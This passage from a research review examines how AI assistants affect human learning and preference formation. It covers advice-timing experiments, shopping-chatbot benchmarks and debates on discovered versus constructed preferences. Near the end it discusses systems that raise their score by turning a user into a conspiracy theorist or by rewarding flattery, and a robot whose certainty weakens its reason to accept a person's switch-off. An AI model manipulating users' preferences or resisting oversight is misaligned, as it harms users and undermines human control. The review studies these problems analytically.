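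The algorithm in this model is designed only to make the doctor's estimates accurate, whereas the shop that sells wine and cheese only as a pair has a motive to keep its customers ignorant. Noti and colleagues note that people may see the same behaviour as helpful simplification in one setting and manipulation in another. Withholding an unfamiliar blood test might be acceptable, but not if the doctor orders a costly or invasive test in its place.

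The main results assume that the algorithm is given the true weights, the doctor's beliefs and the speed of learning. If it wrongly assumed that the doctor never learns, it would order tests 2 and 3 forever, however patient it was. The doctor would then never use test 1, so the doctor's estimates would not reveal the mistake. The counting assistant likewise cannot detect its own error.

### Advice that is always there

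A person may stop judging when the assistant is nearly always right and judging takes effort. Suppose a diner would give up 0.02 satisfying meals to avoid thinking through the menu, and 0.25 to avoid a bad choice by the assistant. If the assistant chooses badly 10% of the time, a diner who catches every mistake gains an average of 0.025 per meal, so thinking is worth the effort. At 5%, the gain is only 0.0125, too little to justify the effort. A diner who considers only tonight's dinner, and not what they would learn by thinking, will stop thinking once the error rate falls below 8%.

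Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested whether giving advice less often would help. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or commit another crime if released beforehand. Each worker judged 50 real cases and gave their own estimate before any advice appeared. The researchers assigned them at random to one of five conditions:

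| When the algorithm's estimate appeared | Accuracy score of final estimates | Advice followed exactly | Own first estimate at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | n/a | 52.5% |
| In every case | 0.770 | 30.5% | 58.0% |
| At random, in about a quarter of cases | 0.755 | 68.3% | 56.8% |
| When a trained program expected it to help | 0.781 | 73.5% | 62.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% | 60.6% |

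The score is one minus the squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The last condition isn't achievable in practice, because it relied on knowing how each case had turned out. The trained program in the fourth condition took the case and the worker's first estimate as input, and it gave advice about 37% of the time. Its users did better than those who got advice in every case.

People followed advice much more readily when they received it less often. The wording of the advice may explain some of the gap between conditions, so Noti and Chen also compared people within the random group, where some happened to get more advice than others. Those who got less advice followed it more often (correlation −0.23). But the program gave no advice when a worker's estimate already matched the algorithm's, so people who tended to agree with the algorithm saw less advice and may have been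 readier to accept it anyway.

Workers' unaided estimates also improved relative to the algorithm, matching or beating it more often as the experiment went on, but only in the last two conditions. The improvement was much weaker when Noti and Chen compared the estimates with what the defendants actually did. Because a tie counted as being at least as accurate, workers could match the algorithm more often simply by learning to give the same answers.

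Constant advice seems to have caused some of this copying. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero. People without advice estimated zero 10.5% of the time, and those estimates were more accurate than their average. People who saw the algorithm's estimate in every case estimated zero only about 2% of the time, so they had largely stopped making a kind of estimate they were good at. People helped by the trained program still estimated zero 11% of the time.

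People here were still making their own judgements, since everyone had to commit to an estimate before seeing any advice, and those with constant advice usually rejected it. Even so, their judgements moved towards the algorithm's, much as suggestions changed slot machine players' later choices more than their immediate ones.

### From skills to tastes

None of these studies measured how people find out what they like, which is different from learning a skill. A chatbot can give a student the finished solution to an equation, and a teacher can check whether it is right. An assistant can't tell a diner in the same way whether they like a dish, because nobody can check that until the diner has eaten it. The assistant can only serve the dish, and the diner learns as much from eating it as if they had chosen it themselves. In the tea-or-coffee game, the person learned their own taste when the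 robot made the drink for them. The lower test scores in Turkey therefore don't show how much a recommender slows people down in learning what they like.

Some of the lessons probably carry over. People can't learn from an experience they don't have, whether that is making a programming error or eating the new dish. How well people do while being helped can also be a poor guide to how much they are learning. A diner who reliably gets 0.55 from the favourite every week looks well served, as the students did during practice.

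Choosing is also partly a skill. People learn to tell from a menu or a trailer whether they will like something, and they may get worse at this, or never get good at it, if an assistant always chooses. A diner who has always taken suggestions might know which of those dishes they like and still be poor at predicting whether they will like a new one. None of these trials tested this conjecture.

The doctor's problem is only partly like that of a diner choosing a dish. Patience matters with a new dish, as it does with an unfamiliar test. But the algorithm knows which test is most informative, while an assistant helping a diner doesn't know which dish is best and might spend the evening on a worse one.

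### Tries the person would not have made

Help can also speed up learning, as forced tries do for a greedy diner. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari randomly assigned 274 people to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help with mathematics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though the two hint groups didn't differ significantly from each other. The Turkish students who got hints showed no such gain, perhaps because their classmates without AI still had textbooks and notes to learn from.

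The model of the doctor contains both effects. Suppose the doctor gives a useful test no weight and would never order it. If the algorithm orders it anyway, the error doesn't increase at first, because ignoring a result is no worse than not having it. Once the doctor starts to learn from the test, the doctor's estimates improve. So even an impatient algorithm should order the test if there is room for it.

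Test 1 is the opposite case, because the doctor overrates it. Noti and colleagues don't model a doctor who picks tests alone, but one who believes test 1 matters most would presumably order it. A doctor who learns in one step would make a large mistake with the first patient and read the test correctly from then on. An algorithm with a patience below 0.64 prevents that mistake but leaves the doctor with an error of 0.09 for every later patient. It does harm here because, without it, the doctor would have ordered test 1 and learned from the result.

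## How can a conversational assistant help someone form a preference?

The assistants in the earlier models could order a dish, recommend a film or choose a medical test, but they couldn't hold a conversation. A chatbot can ask people what they want, which works well if they know. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can tell it their size and budget, but can't say how deep they want the lugs, the raised rubber treads on the sole. Lug depth affects what terrain is safe to walk on.

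The boots example comes from *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), which argues that most shopping chatbots, and most tests of them, assume an expert user who can state every preference when asked. With such a user, a chatbot does best by asking as many questions as it can at the start. A first-time buyer asked the same questions will have no answer or will guess. A guess may be worse than no answer, because the chatbot will then search for boots that match it.

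### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues propose a model called CoPref, short for co-constructed preferences. Every item has features, such as price or lug depth. The shopper has a target item, and their preferred value for each feature is whatever value the target has. At turn t, though, the shopper is aware of only some of these preferences. That set is the preference state, S_t. It starts small and grows during the conversation:

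S_{t+1} = S_t plus any features that the assistant's message opened.

The shopper can answer questions only from this state. At the end, they also judge the recommendations only by the features in it.

What it takes to open a feature depends on its kind. The three kinds come from information economics, where researchers have sorted product features this way since the 1970s:

- Search features, such as price or size, need only a question, because the shopper already knows what they want.
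- Experience features need examples. The shopper will know what they like when they see it, but not before.
- Credence features need an explanation, because the shopper lacks the knowledge to judge them. Few people have a view on viscose versus lyocell until someone tells them how the fabrics differ.

Examples and explanations also open search features, but in the model, examples never open a credence feature and explanations never open an experience feature. Older economic work treated a feature's kind as the same for everyone, while CoPref lets it vary from person to person. For example, an experienced hiker could answer the question about lug depth at once.

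Suppose width is an experience feature and lug depth is a credence feature for the first-time buyer. The shop has 100 boots in the right size, price and colour. Twenty of them are also wide enough, and only one of those has the right lugs. The last column gives the buyer's chance of ending up with that boot if the conversation stopped there and the assistant recommended five boots that fitted everything the buyer had mentioned.

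| Turn | What the assistant does | Shopper's preference state | Chance of the right boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | Size, price, colour | 1% |
| 1 | Asks what width and lug depth the shopper wants | Unchanged | 1% |
| 2 | Shows a narrow boot and a wide one, and points out the difference | Size, price, colour, width | 5% |
| 3 | Explains that deep lugs grip mud and shallow ones suit hard paths | Size, price, colour, width, lug depth | 100% |

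At the start, the shopper is unlikely to end up with the right boot. It has only a 5% chance of being among the five recommended, and even if it is, a shopper who can't judge width or lugs has only a one-in-five chance of picking it. Better searching can't fix either problem, because the assistant has no more criteria to search by.

### Twenty-five people and a sweater

Saracay and colleagues tested the model's assumptions with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person answered questions about ten features, including price, neckline and material. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then answered the question again.

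Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations, while the other 56% asked for only one. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way, which supports the idea that a feature's kind depends on the person.

The study is good evidence that people often have no ready answer, but weaker evidence that examples and explanations help in the ways the model describes. Participants chose which kind of help they received, and nobody was given the other kind or simply asked the question again for comparison. Some might have typed an answer the second time without the help. Typing an answer is also weak evidence of having formed a preference, since nobody had to choose or wear a sweater. Saracay and colleagues recruited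 a small, mostly young sample by word of mouth.

### The CoShop benchmark

CoShop tests chatbots on simulated shoppers who follow the CoPref model. It covers clothes from H&M, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads, with 100 shoppers in each domain. Each shopper represents a real person in the records. The target item is the last one that person bought or, for films and books, the last one they rated at least four stars out of five. At the start, clothes shoppers are aware of about 4 of their 37 preferences on average, and film shoppers of fewer than 2 of their 88.

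Each test has four stages:

1. The chatbot talks with the shopper for up to five turns. It can ask at most 20 questions and show at most 10 items.
2. It searches the catalogue, retrieving up to 250 items.
3. It writes a report recommending five items.
4. The shopper picks one of the five, using only the preferences they have formed by then.

The chatbot succeeds only if the shopper picks the target. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, plays the shopper and sees only the current preference state when it answers.

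Averaged over the three domains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start and 27.6% of the time when it had to find them out in conversation. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any domain in the conversational setting.

| Model | Clothes, all preferences stated | Clothes, in conversation | Films, in conversation | Books, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
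| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The comparison is fairest for clothes, where every model did well when it knew what the shopper wanted. With films and books, some models also struggled to search. Haiku ran out of room for text in 96 of 100 runs in each of these two domains, even with every preference stated, and GPT-5.2 found just 31% of the films. Only Sonnet scored above 90% in all three domains when it had the full list of preferences, so its fall to 27.6% is the clearest evidence that the conversation was the problem.

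Saracay and colleagues also tried an easier shopper, for whom every feature was a search feature. With this shopper, GPT-5.2 succeeded 84% of the time on clothes. Of the 41 points it lost between the full list and the CoPref shopper, 13 therefore came from having to ask about preferences, and 28 came from preferences that questions couldn't reveal. GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b both did better with the CoPref film viewers than with the easier ones, so the paper's claim that scores dropped at each step for every model and dataset isn't quite right.

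Although GPT-4.1 mini is one of the smaller models, it did best in conversation, averaging 36% across the three domains. It also opened the largest share of shoppers' preferences in every domain, from 38% for books to 54% for clothes.

### Weak reports and preferences that never formed

GPT-5.2 did best with clothes, where the shopper picked the target item in 56% of conversations. In 35%, the target wasn't among the assistant's five recommendations, and in the remaining 9%, it was recommended but the shopper chose something else.

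Saracay and colleagues trace the 9 lost at the final choice, and similar losses for the other models, to two causes. Some reports left out or misstated features, so the shopper couldn't tell that an item was right. Some shoppers had formed too few preferences to tell the five items apart. To separate the causes, they reran the final choice with complete descriptions of the items, which helped gpt-oss-120b a lot and two other models slightly. They then also gave the shoppers all their preferences. For every model except gpt-oss-120b, missing preferences accounted for most of the loss. Missing preferences also account for many of the 35 cases in which the target never made the list, because a chatbot can't search for something the shopper hasn't mentioned.

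The chatbots mostly relied on questions, typically asking six to ten per conversation and giving no explanations. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something shoppers had already said. One shopper who wanted a plain black T-shirt for under $30 was asked eight times in a single message whether they were "still set on" some detail. GPT-5.2 also stopped after two turns in 37% of conversations, though it could have used five.

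Showing items worked less well than it should have, because the chatbots tended to mention features the shopper already knew about. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, a shopper who asked for more detail about an item was told about the same features again. Haiku described items that didn't exist in 47% of its conversations.

Saracay and colleagues tried a crude fix, replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with full catalogue entries. The share of preferences that shoppers formed rose from 44% to 61%, and the success rate rose from 36% to 46%. They also gave two models access to the shopper's past purchases or ratings. Both then scored lower in all three domains, even though those records had determined which features were search, experience or credence for each shopper.

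The finding that chatbots don't explain things deserves some caution. Their instructions described all three situations and told them to explain unfamiliar features, but also to keep messages brief. The program that tracked the conversations counted an explanation only if it filled at least a paragraph and covered the shopper's preferred value. One sentence about lugs and mud, as in the boots example, would not have counted, so the program may have missed some useful explanations.

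The program also misjudged some questions. When it decided that a question had nothing to do with a shopper's features, human judges agreed only 59% of the time. Some shoppers therefore said they didn't know when they should have had an answer.

### What the simulated shopper leaves out

The labels in CoShop are a rough match for the ideas behind them. Saracay and colleagues couldn't ask past customers what they understood, so they inferred it from how often each person had chosen a feature:

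s = log₂(share of the catalogue with this value / share of the person's past choices with this value).

A value is a search feature if s is below −1, which means the person chooses it more than twice as often as expected by chance. It is an experience feature if s is at least −1 but below 1, and a credence feature if s is 1 or above or the person has never chosen it. If 10% of the clothes in the catalogue are black, for example, black is a search feature for someone whose purchases are 25% black, an experience feature at 12% and a credence feature at 4%.

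This measures how unusual a choice was for the person, not how much they needed to learn. With books, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 readers, so in principle a chatbot has to write a paragraph about authors before a reader can want a particular author. The benchmark therefore tests whether chatbots bring up things people haven't thought of better than it tests whether chatbots choose the right kind of help.

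CoPref also simplifies how preferences form. The shopper needs only one suitable message to form a preference, and never forgets or revises it. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real people may need to see examples before they realise they need an explanation, or may change their minds. They point out that the chatbots did badly even though these simplifications make the shopper easier to help.

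More importantly, although CoPref is a model of how preferences are constructed, the shopper's preferred value for every feature is fixed before the conversation begins, and the assistant can only reveal it. In the terms used earlier for the diner, the shopper's taste is fixed but unknown. The assistant can't talk a shopper into wanting wide boots, because the shopper either wanted them all along or didn't. With real shoppers, the assistant's choice of examples and the wording of its explanations could change what they want.

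With a fixed target, choosing another dress that the shopper would have liked just as much also counts as a failure. Saracay and colleagues report a more lenient score, out of 100, for how closely the chosen item resembles the target. On clothes, GPT-5.2 scored about 92, compared with 68 for a simple program that searched using the shopper's opening preferences and then ranked the results at random. On books, GPT-5.2 scored 77 and the simple program scored 76.

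### Preferences that people know but don't mention

A chatbot may also miss a preference that the person knows but hasn't thought to mention. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots on this case. One language model played a user with fixed preferences who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. The chatbot under test asked one question per turn, and a third model judged whether the chatbot's answer fitted every preference. The tasks were playing 20 Questions, answering questions on topics such as travel and personal finance, and summarising texts.

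Success ranged from 32% to 98% across the tasks and settings, and tended to fall as the number of hidden preferences rose from one to three. In one example, a traveller who avoids spicy food wants restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini's questions were broad, and the third revealed this preference. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, started with questions about regional dishes and festivals and got to spice only on its fifth.

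In this setting, the person always knows the answer to the assistant's questions, so every feature is what CoPref calls a search feature. Good questions are therefore enough, and the skill is in ordering them sensibly. The four chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

### Telling people where to look

Someone can also know what they want and fail to show it because they can't attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the example of a person teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. The person carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but gives little attention to how close the arm comes to people. A robot that learns from these demonstrations may learn to ignore its distance from people.

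Their robot first works out which features the demonstrations taught badly. It keeps its beliefs about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple, don't matter. It then shows the person two movements and asks which is better, and it tells them which feature to focus on. The model of the answer is a version of Boltzmann rationality:

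probability of choosing movement A ∝ exp(Σ βₗ · wₗ · φₗ(A)).

Here φₗ(A) is how much of feature l the movement has, wₗ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βₗ is how much attention they give it. The explanation is supposed to set βₗ to zero for every feature except the neglected ones. The robot can then treat the answer as evidence about those features alone.

In a study with 12 people, discarding the bad beliefs and adding explanations each helped the robot recover the right reward after ten questions. Together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. With explanations, people found the questions easier to answer and reported less mental effort. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't clearly rank the versions with explanations higher.

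The participants knew the answer because Merker and colleagues had told them the four goals and shown them three good movements. The explanations in this study also differed from those in CoPref. They directed attention to a feature the person already understood, so they would not help someone who had never heard of lugs.

The simulations point to a drawback of narrowing attention that would apply to shoppers too. When only one feature was neglected, the explanations helped for the first few questions and then made the robot's estimates worse. Answers about a single feature don't show how the person weighs it against the others. A shopper told to compare two pairs of boots only on width will say which fits better, but not how much more they would pay for the better fit.

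### Proposals a person can judge

When a chatbot shows a shopper an example, or offers a writer a new draft, the person has to be able to judge it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that proposes changes to something the person is working on. The person accepts or rejects each one. A large change might be a great improvement and still be too much work to check, as when a programmer receives a complete rewrite of their code. The chance that the person accepts is

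σ(κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)]),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and ΔV is how much better the proposal is by the person's own standards. The distance d is how far the proposal is from what they have now, and g turns that distance into a difficulty. The number ρ is how much difficulty puts this person off, and κ is how decisively they respond.

A person may reject a proposal because it was bad or because it was too hard to judge, so the assistant needs to learn ρ as well as the person's tastes. Suppose κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, the gain equals the distance, and the difficulty is the distance squared. The last column below gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one answer helps to estimate ρ.

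| Distance of the proposal | Gain | Cost of judging it | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an assistant learns most by proposing a change that the person is more likely to reject than accept. Small changes reveal little because almost anyone can judge them, and huge ones reveal little because almost everyone rejects them. An assistant that only tries to get its suggestions accepted will therefore learn slowly how large a change the person can handle.

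One planner looks two proposals ahead and takes into account what it would learn from each answer. In a simulated task where proposals were hard to judge, it reached the person's preferred goal 51.5% of the time, while the best planner that considered only the next proposal did so 21.5% of the time. When proposals were easy to judge, it had no advantage. In a second task it succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a planner that also looked two steps ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first answer. All the participants were simulated and followed the same formula that the planner assumed.

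The person in this model has fixed preferences and applies them correctly to anything close to what they already have. They are unsure only about proposals far from it, and their ρ never changes. The assistant can learn how large a step the person can judge, but it can't help them judge larger ones. A first-time buyer in this model would find an unfamiliar boot as hard to assess after seeing fifty pairs as after seeing one.

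## Is there a fixed preference to be learned?

The assistive bandit and most of the work that followed it treat a person's tastes as unknown but fixed. Even CoPref gives each simulated shopper a target item before the conversation starts. Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether real tastes are fixed.

### Preferences that people discover

The view closest to the bandit models is what the economist Charles Plott called the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarises it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences but doesn't always act on them. Biases can sway people who face an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience they make "considered choices" that reflect their stable underlying preferences. On this view,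 a diner's odd early orders are part of finding out what they like, and their later orders can be trusted.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, tested how fully people discover their preferences. In their online experiment, people chose repeatedly among fictitious goods. The experimenters had fixed how much each good was worth, and participants started with only a guess at those values. According to the published version, *Preference discovery* (2025), participants eventually learned most of their preferences but not all. They reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds and tried new goods less often as time went on.

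Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, conclude that choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what the person would like best. Learning is less likely for people who are impatient, risk-averse or poor, and for goods that are rare, expensive or unappealing at first sight. The theory also predicts that people grow too pessimistic about whatever they haven't tried. Someone who overrates a good will try it and find out, but they won't try one they underrate.

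The experiment is good evidence about how people search for a preference that already exists. It can't show that tastes outside the laboratory exist in advance, because the experimenters created the preferences used in the study.

### Preferences that people construct

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff and the consumer researcher James Bettman are among those who developed the opposing view, that people often construct a preference as they choose. According to *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), the preference people express can depend on the method of asking as well as the wording. People may rank the same options differently when they choose between them, rate them or put a price on them. If a diner picks the fish over the lamb but would pay more for the lamb, an assistant can't tell from those answers which dish the diner prefers.

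An experiment in a pub shows that context can affect the experience itself. In *Try it, you'll like it* (2006), patrons compared ordinary beer with "MIT brew", the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another heard about it before tasting, and a third heard about it after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred. Only the patrons who heard beforehand liked the brew significantly less than those who never knew. If the news had only given patrons a reason to rate the beer lower, it should have had the same effect after the tasting. The researchers suggest that hearing about the vinegar first changed how the beer tasted.

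A defender of discovered preferences could reply that beer someone knows to contain vinegar may be a different good from the same beer drunk unknowingly, and that people could have a fixed liking for each. This saves the theory but makes it much less useful to an assistant, because each way of describing a dish becomes a separate arm. The assistant then helps to choose the arm whenever it describes the food.

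Sugden and three colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis on choices between gambles and found that people often kept breaking the standard rules of rational choice even after repeated experience with real incentives. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already criticised the hypothesis in 1996 for treating sensible choices as normal and using psychology only to explain mistakes. He drew a comparison with vision, where people overestimate distances in fog. This is evidence that they use blur to judge distance, which is also how they often get distances right.

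In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman argued that people often know which of two conflicting answers better represents them. He didn't conclude that people have no real preferences. In one of his examples, people decide whether to buy a theatre ticket after losing either a ticket or the same amount of cash. People who were asked about the lost ticket first often refused to buy, then said they would buy when asked about the lost cash. People who were asked about the cash first said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman took this to mean that people regard the cash answer as closer to their "true self".

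Kahneman thought that people can often say which of their conflicting answers is their own, but he also gave a case where they couldn't. When people saw that they had chosen differently depending on whether a description counted lives saved or lives lost, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer felt more like their own. Both observations were informal. Sugden doubts that people think much in terms of a true self, or that they would identify the same one in different contexts.

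### Experiences that change the person judging

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a different problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way. Tasting durian for the first time is a small example, and it fits the bandit model well because the person then knows whether they like it. Other experiences also change what people care about. Paul's examples include having a child and the imagined case of becoming a vampire.

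Suppose someone who values quiet and independence is deciding whether to have a child. By their present standards, they might score life without children at 0.7 and life as a parent at 0.3. Once they are a parent, they might score the same two lives at 0.2 and 0.8. A bandit learner could treat the 0.8 as evidence that parenthood was better all along. But the person wasn't mistaken about their earlier standards. Becoming a parent replaced those standards, and the person can't go back to life without children with the old ones.

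Testimony from contented parents doesn't remove the difficulty, because they report how parenthood looks to people it has changed, and the person deciding isn't yet one of them. Paul suggests someone in this position can decide by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. That gives them a reason to choose, but an assistant still has no number to maximise.

Plott and his critics disagree about whether people have stable preferences. Paul's argument would apply even if people had stable preferences before a transformative experience and stable preferences after it, because the two sets would conflict.

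### Regret without a benchmark

Tastes can also change gradually. Suppose the diner's favourite always has a 55% chance of satisfying them. The new dish is an acquired taste, with a chance that starts at 40% and rises five percentage points with every plate until it reaches 80%. The table gives the expected number of satisfying meals in 100, depending on which taste we use to score them.

| Scored by | New dish every time | Favourite every time |
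|---|---|---|
| The diner's taste at the start | 40 | 55 |
| The diner's taste at each meal | 78 | 55 |
| The taste of someone used to the new dish | 80 | 55 |

Here the best option, and so the regret, depends on which row's taste is used. Ordering the new dish every time has a regret of 15 measured by the diner's starting taste and zero measured by the taste they end up with. If the diner never eats the new dish, they never develop the taste in the last row.

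The counting assistant's forced tries are meant to reveal a taste, but they would create this one. Suppose the diner always knows their current rates and asks for whichever dish has the higher rate, with ties going to the favourite. On the doubling schedule, the assistant forces the new dish at meals 1, 2, 4 and 8. After those four plates, the new dish satisfies 60% of the time, so the diner starts asking for it, and by meal 16 it has caught up in the tally. If the assistant had stopped after three plates, the diner would have asked for the favourite forever. The number of forced tries decides the outcome, but to the assistant the diner seems to have discovered a preference.

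Most people wouldn't mind acquiring a taste for a dish. They might mind other changes that look the same in the arithmetic.

### Whose judgement should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Unlike in most models of step-by-step decisions, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind θ (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI system's actions can change. If no single plan is best according to every θ the person could reach, they call the problem "normatively ambiguous".

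Their main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob gives a score of −100 to being shown one. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further one +100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that Bob scores each step as he experiences it. Showing him a conspiracy theory at each of five steps then earns −100 + 4 × 100 = 300.

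Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which version of Bob should do the scoring. The table shows each answer applied to the five steps, with Bob starting in his natural state.

| Who does the scoring | Does the system show conspiracy theories? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Yes, 300 against 0 | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Bob at the end | Yes, 500 against 0 | Earlier objections count for nothing |
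| Bob at the start | No, −500 against 0 | Had he started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | No, −500 against 0 | The system can't help him grow beyond that |
| Bob at each moment, with any influence on him forbidden | No | Little may be left for the system to do |
| Bob now, looking only one step ahead | No | The system ignores later harm, as with clickbait |
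| One version of Bob that somebody picks | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| Every possible Bob, none of them worse off than if the system did nothing | No | Often only inaction passes |

A system scored by the person's starting preferences can still push them into a state they hate, even though this scoring looks like protection against manipulation. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will urge him to become a poet and remain one, although once he is a poet he would score every step at −10.

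Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob scores each step himself, showing him a conspiracy theory lowers the total score when the system plans one step ahead and leaves it unchanged when it plans two. A short horizon would therefore protect him. But clickbait raises the score only over short horizons, because it wins a click now and loses the reader's trust later.

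The comparison also roughly applies to existing systems. Recommenders trained on clicks with reinforcement learning are closest to scoring by the person's preferences at each moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers are closest to scoring by the person's preferences at the end, which rewards flattery. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personalised assistants aim at the preferences they currently infer, so they don't allow for changes in the user.

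We can't determine from the numbers alone who should do the scoring. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, every entry in the table could stay the same while most people's verdict changed. Carroll and colleagues also argue that the right answer may not be identifiable from the formal structure. The ambiguity remains even though they assume that the system knows every θ and how its actions change them. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

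Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose limits on how. Their model separates what a system does from how it presents those actions, so it could treat the vinegar and the timing of the news about it as separate influences. One limit restricts conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back with their final preferences, doesn't reject too much of what happened.

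Bob would pass the endorsement test, because he ends up a conspiracy theorist who approves of everything that made him one. The proposal therefore depends on its other limits, which include staying in touch with the facts and a bound on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran also say that inaction always satisfies the strictest of Carroll and colleagues' eight answers, which is slightly unfair. Inaction never makes any version of the person worse off, but it fails the full criterion whenever another plan is better for one version and worse for none.

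### Tastes that change but are always known

In the July 2026 model by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, a person's preference can change every round. The person always sees their current preference, which determines the score for that round. The benchmark is the best pair of fixed rules in hindsight, one for what the person does given each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each thing the person does. This benchmark still applies when preferences change because the rules can stay the same, just as "ask for soup when you want soup" works on any evening.

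This also requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, so the pair's actions can't affect it. The efficient methods then guarantee that the pair's total loss over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), or about √T if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these bounds are 1,000 and 100. The loss is measured against 63% of the best result because of the limit on efficient methods mentioned earlier.

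Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible if preferences can respond to what the pair has done. Suppose a diner craves one of three dishes each night and can press one of two buttons, and the assistant succeeds only if it brings that dish. Over any sequence of nights, the diner craves at least one of the dishes no more than a third of the time. A pair that ignored that dish and used one button for each of the other two would succeed at least two-thirds of the time.

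An opponent who sees past play and picks each night's craving can keep the diner and assistant from succeeding more than half the time. The two choose their rules separately, so they can't coordinate random changes. If two cravings each get through more than half the time, each needs a button that the assistant usually reads as that craving. That uses both buttons, so the third craving gets through less than half the time, and the opponent picks it. The pair falls short of the best result by at least one-sixth of a success per night, however long it plays. If the pair is compared with 63% of the best result instead, the same argument shows a lasting loss only when there are at least five cravings and four buttons.

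The theorem describes an opponent who always picks the craving that is worst for the assistant. A diner whose taste moves towards what they have been eating isn't working against the assistant, so they may be easier to serve than the theorem suggests. But the guarantees don't cover that diner, or one who hasn't yet learned what they like.

### When neither option is better

Most of these models also assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an assistant should drop this assumption. People may judge by several standards, and when those standards conflict, they may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.

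In one of their examples, a person has two hidden utilities, which could stand for pleasure and health. Three of the options have these scores:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| B | 9.47 | 3.05 |
| C | 9.10 | 8.88 |

B is better than A on both utilities, so the person prefers B. The person has no preference between B and C, because B is better on the first utility and C on the second. This is different from finding them equally good, in which case any improvement to B would make the person prefer it to C. Raising B's scores to 9.6 and 3.2 improves it, but the person still doesn't prefer it to C.

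Suppose someone forces the person to choose, as developers do when they ask people which of two chatbot answers is better. The person may pick B today and C next week. A model with a single utility will treat the change as an error and underestimate how rational the person is.

In earlier work, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. The more certain the robot is about what the person wants, and the less rational it takes them to be, the less reason it has to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that with an imperfectly rational person, the robot will stay under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about the person's utility. They recommend letting people say that they can't choose, because data from forced choices could make the robot overestimate the person's mistakes.

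Someone may also fail to choose because two options are too close to tell apart, or because they have tasted each dish only once. A closer look may help in the first case and more meals in the second, but neither helps when the person's standards conflict. In all three cases, the person can switch back and forth between options and leave the same record of choices.

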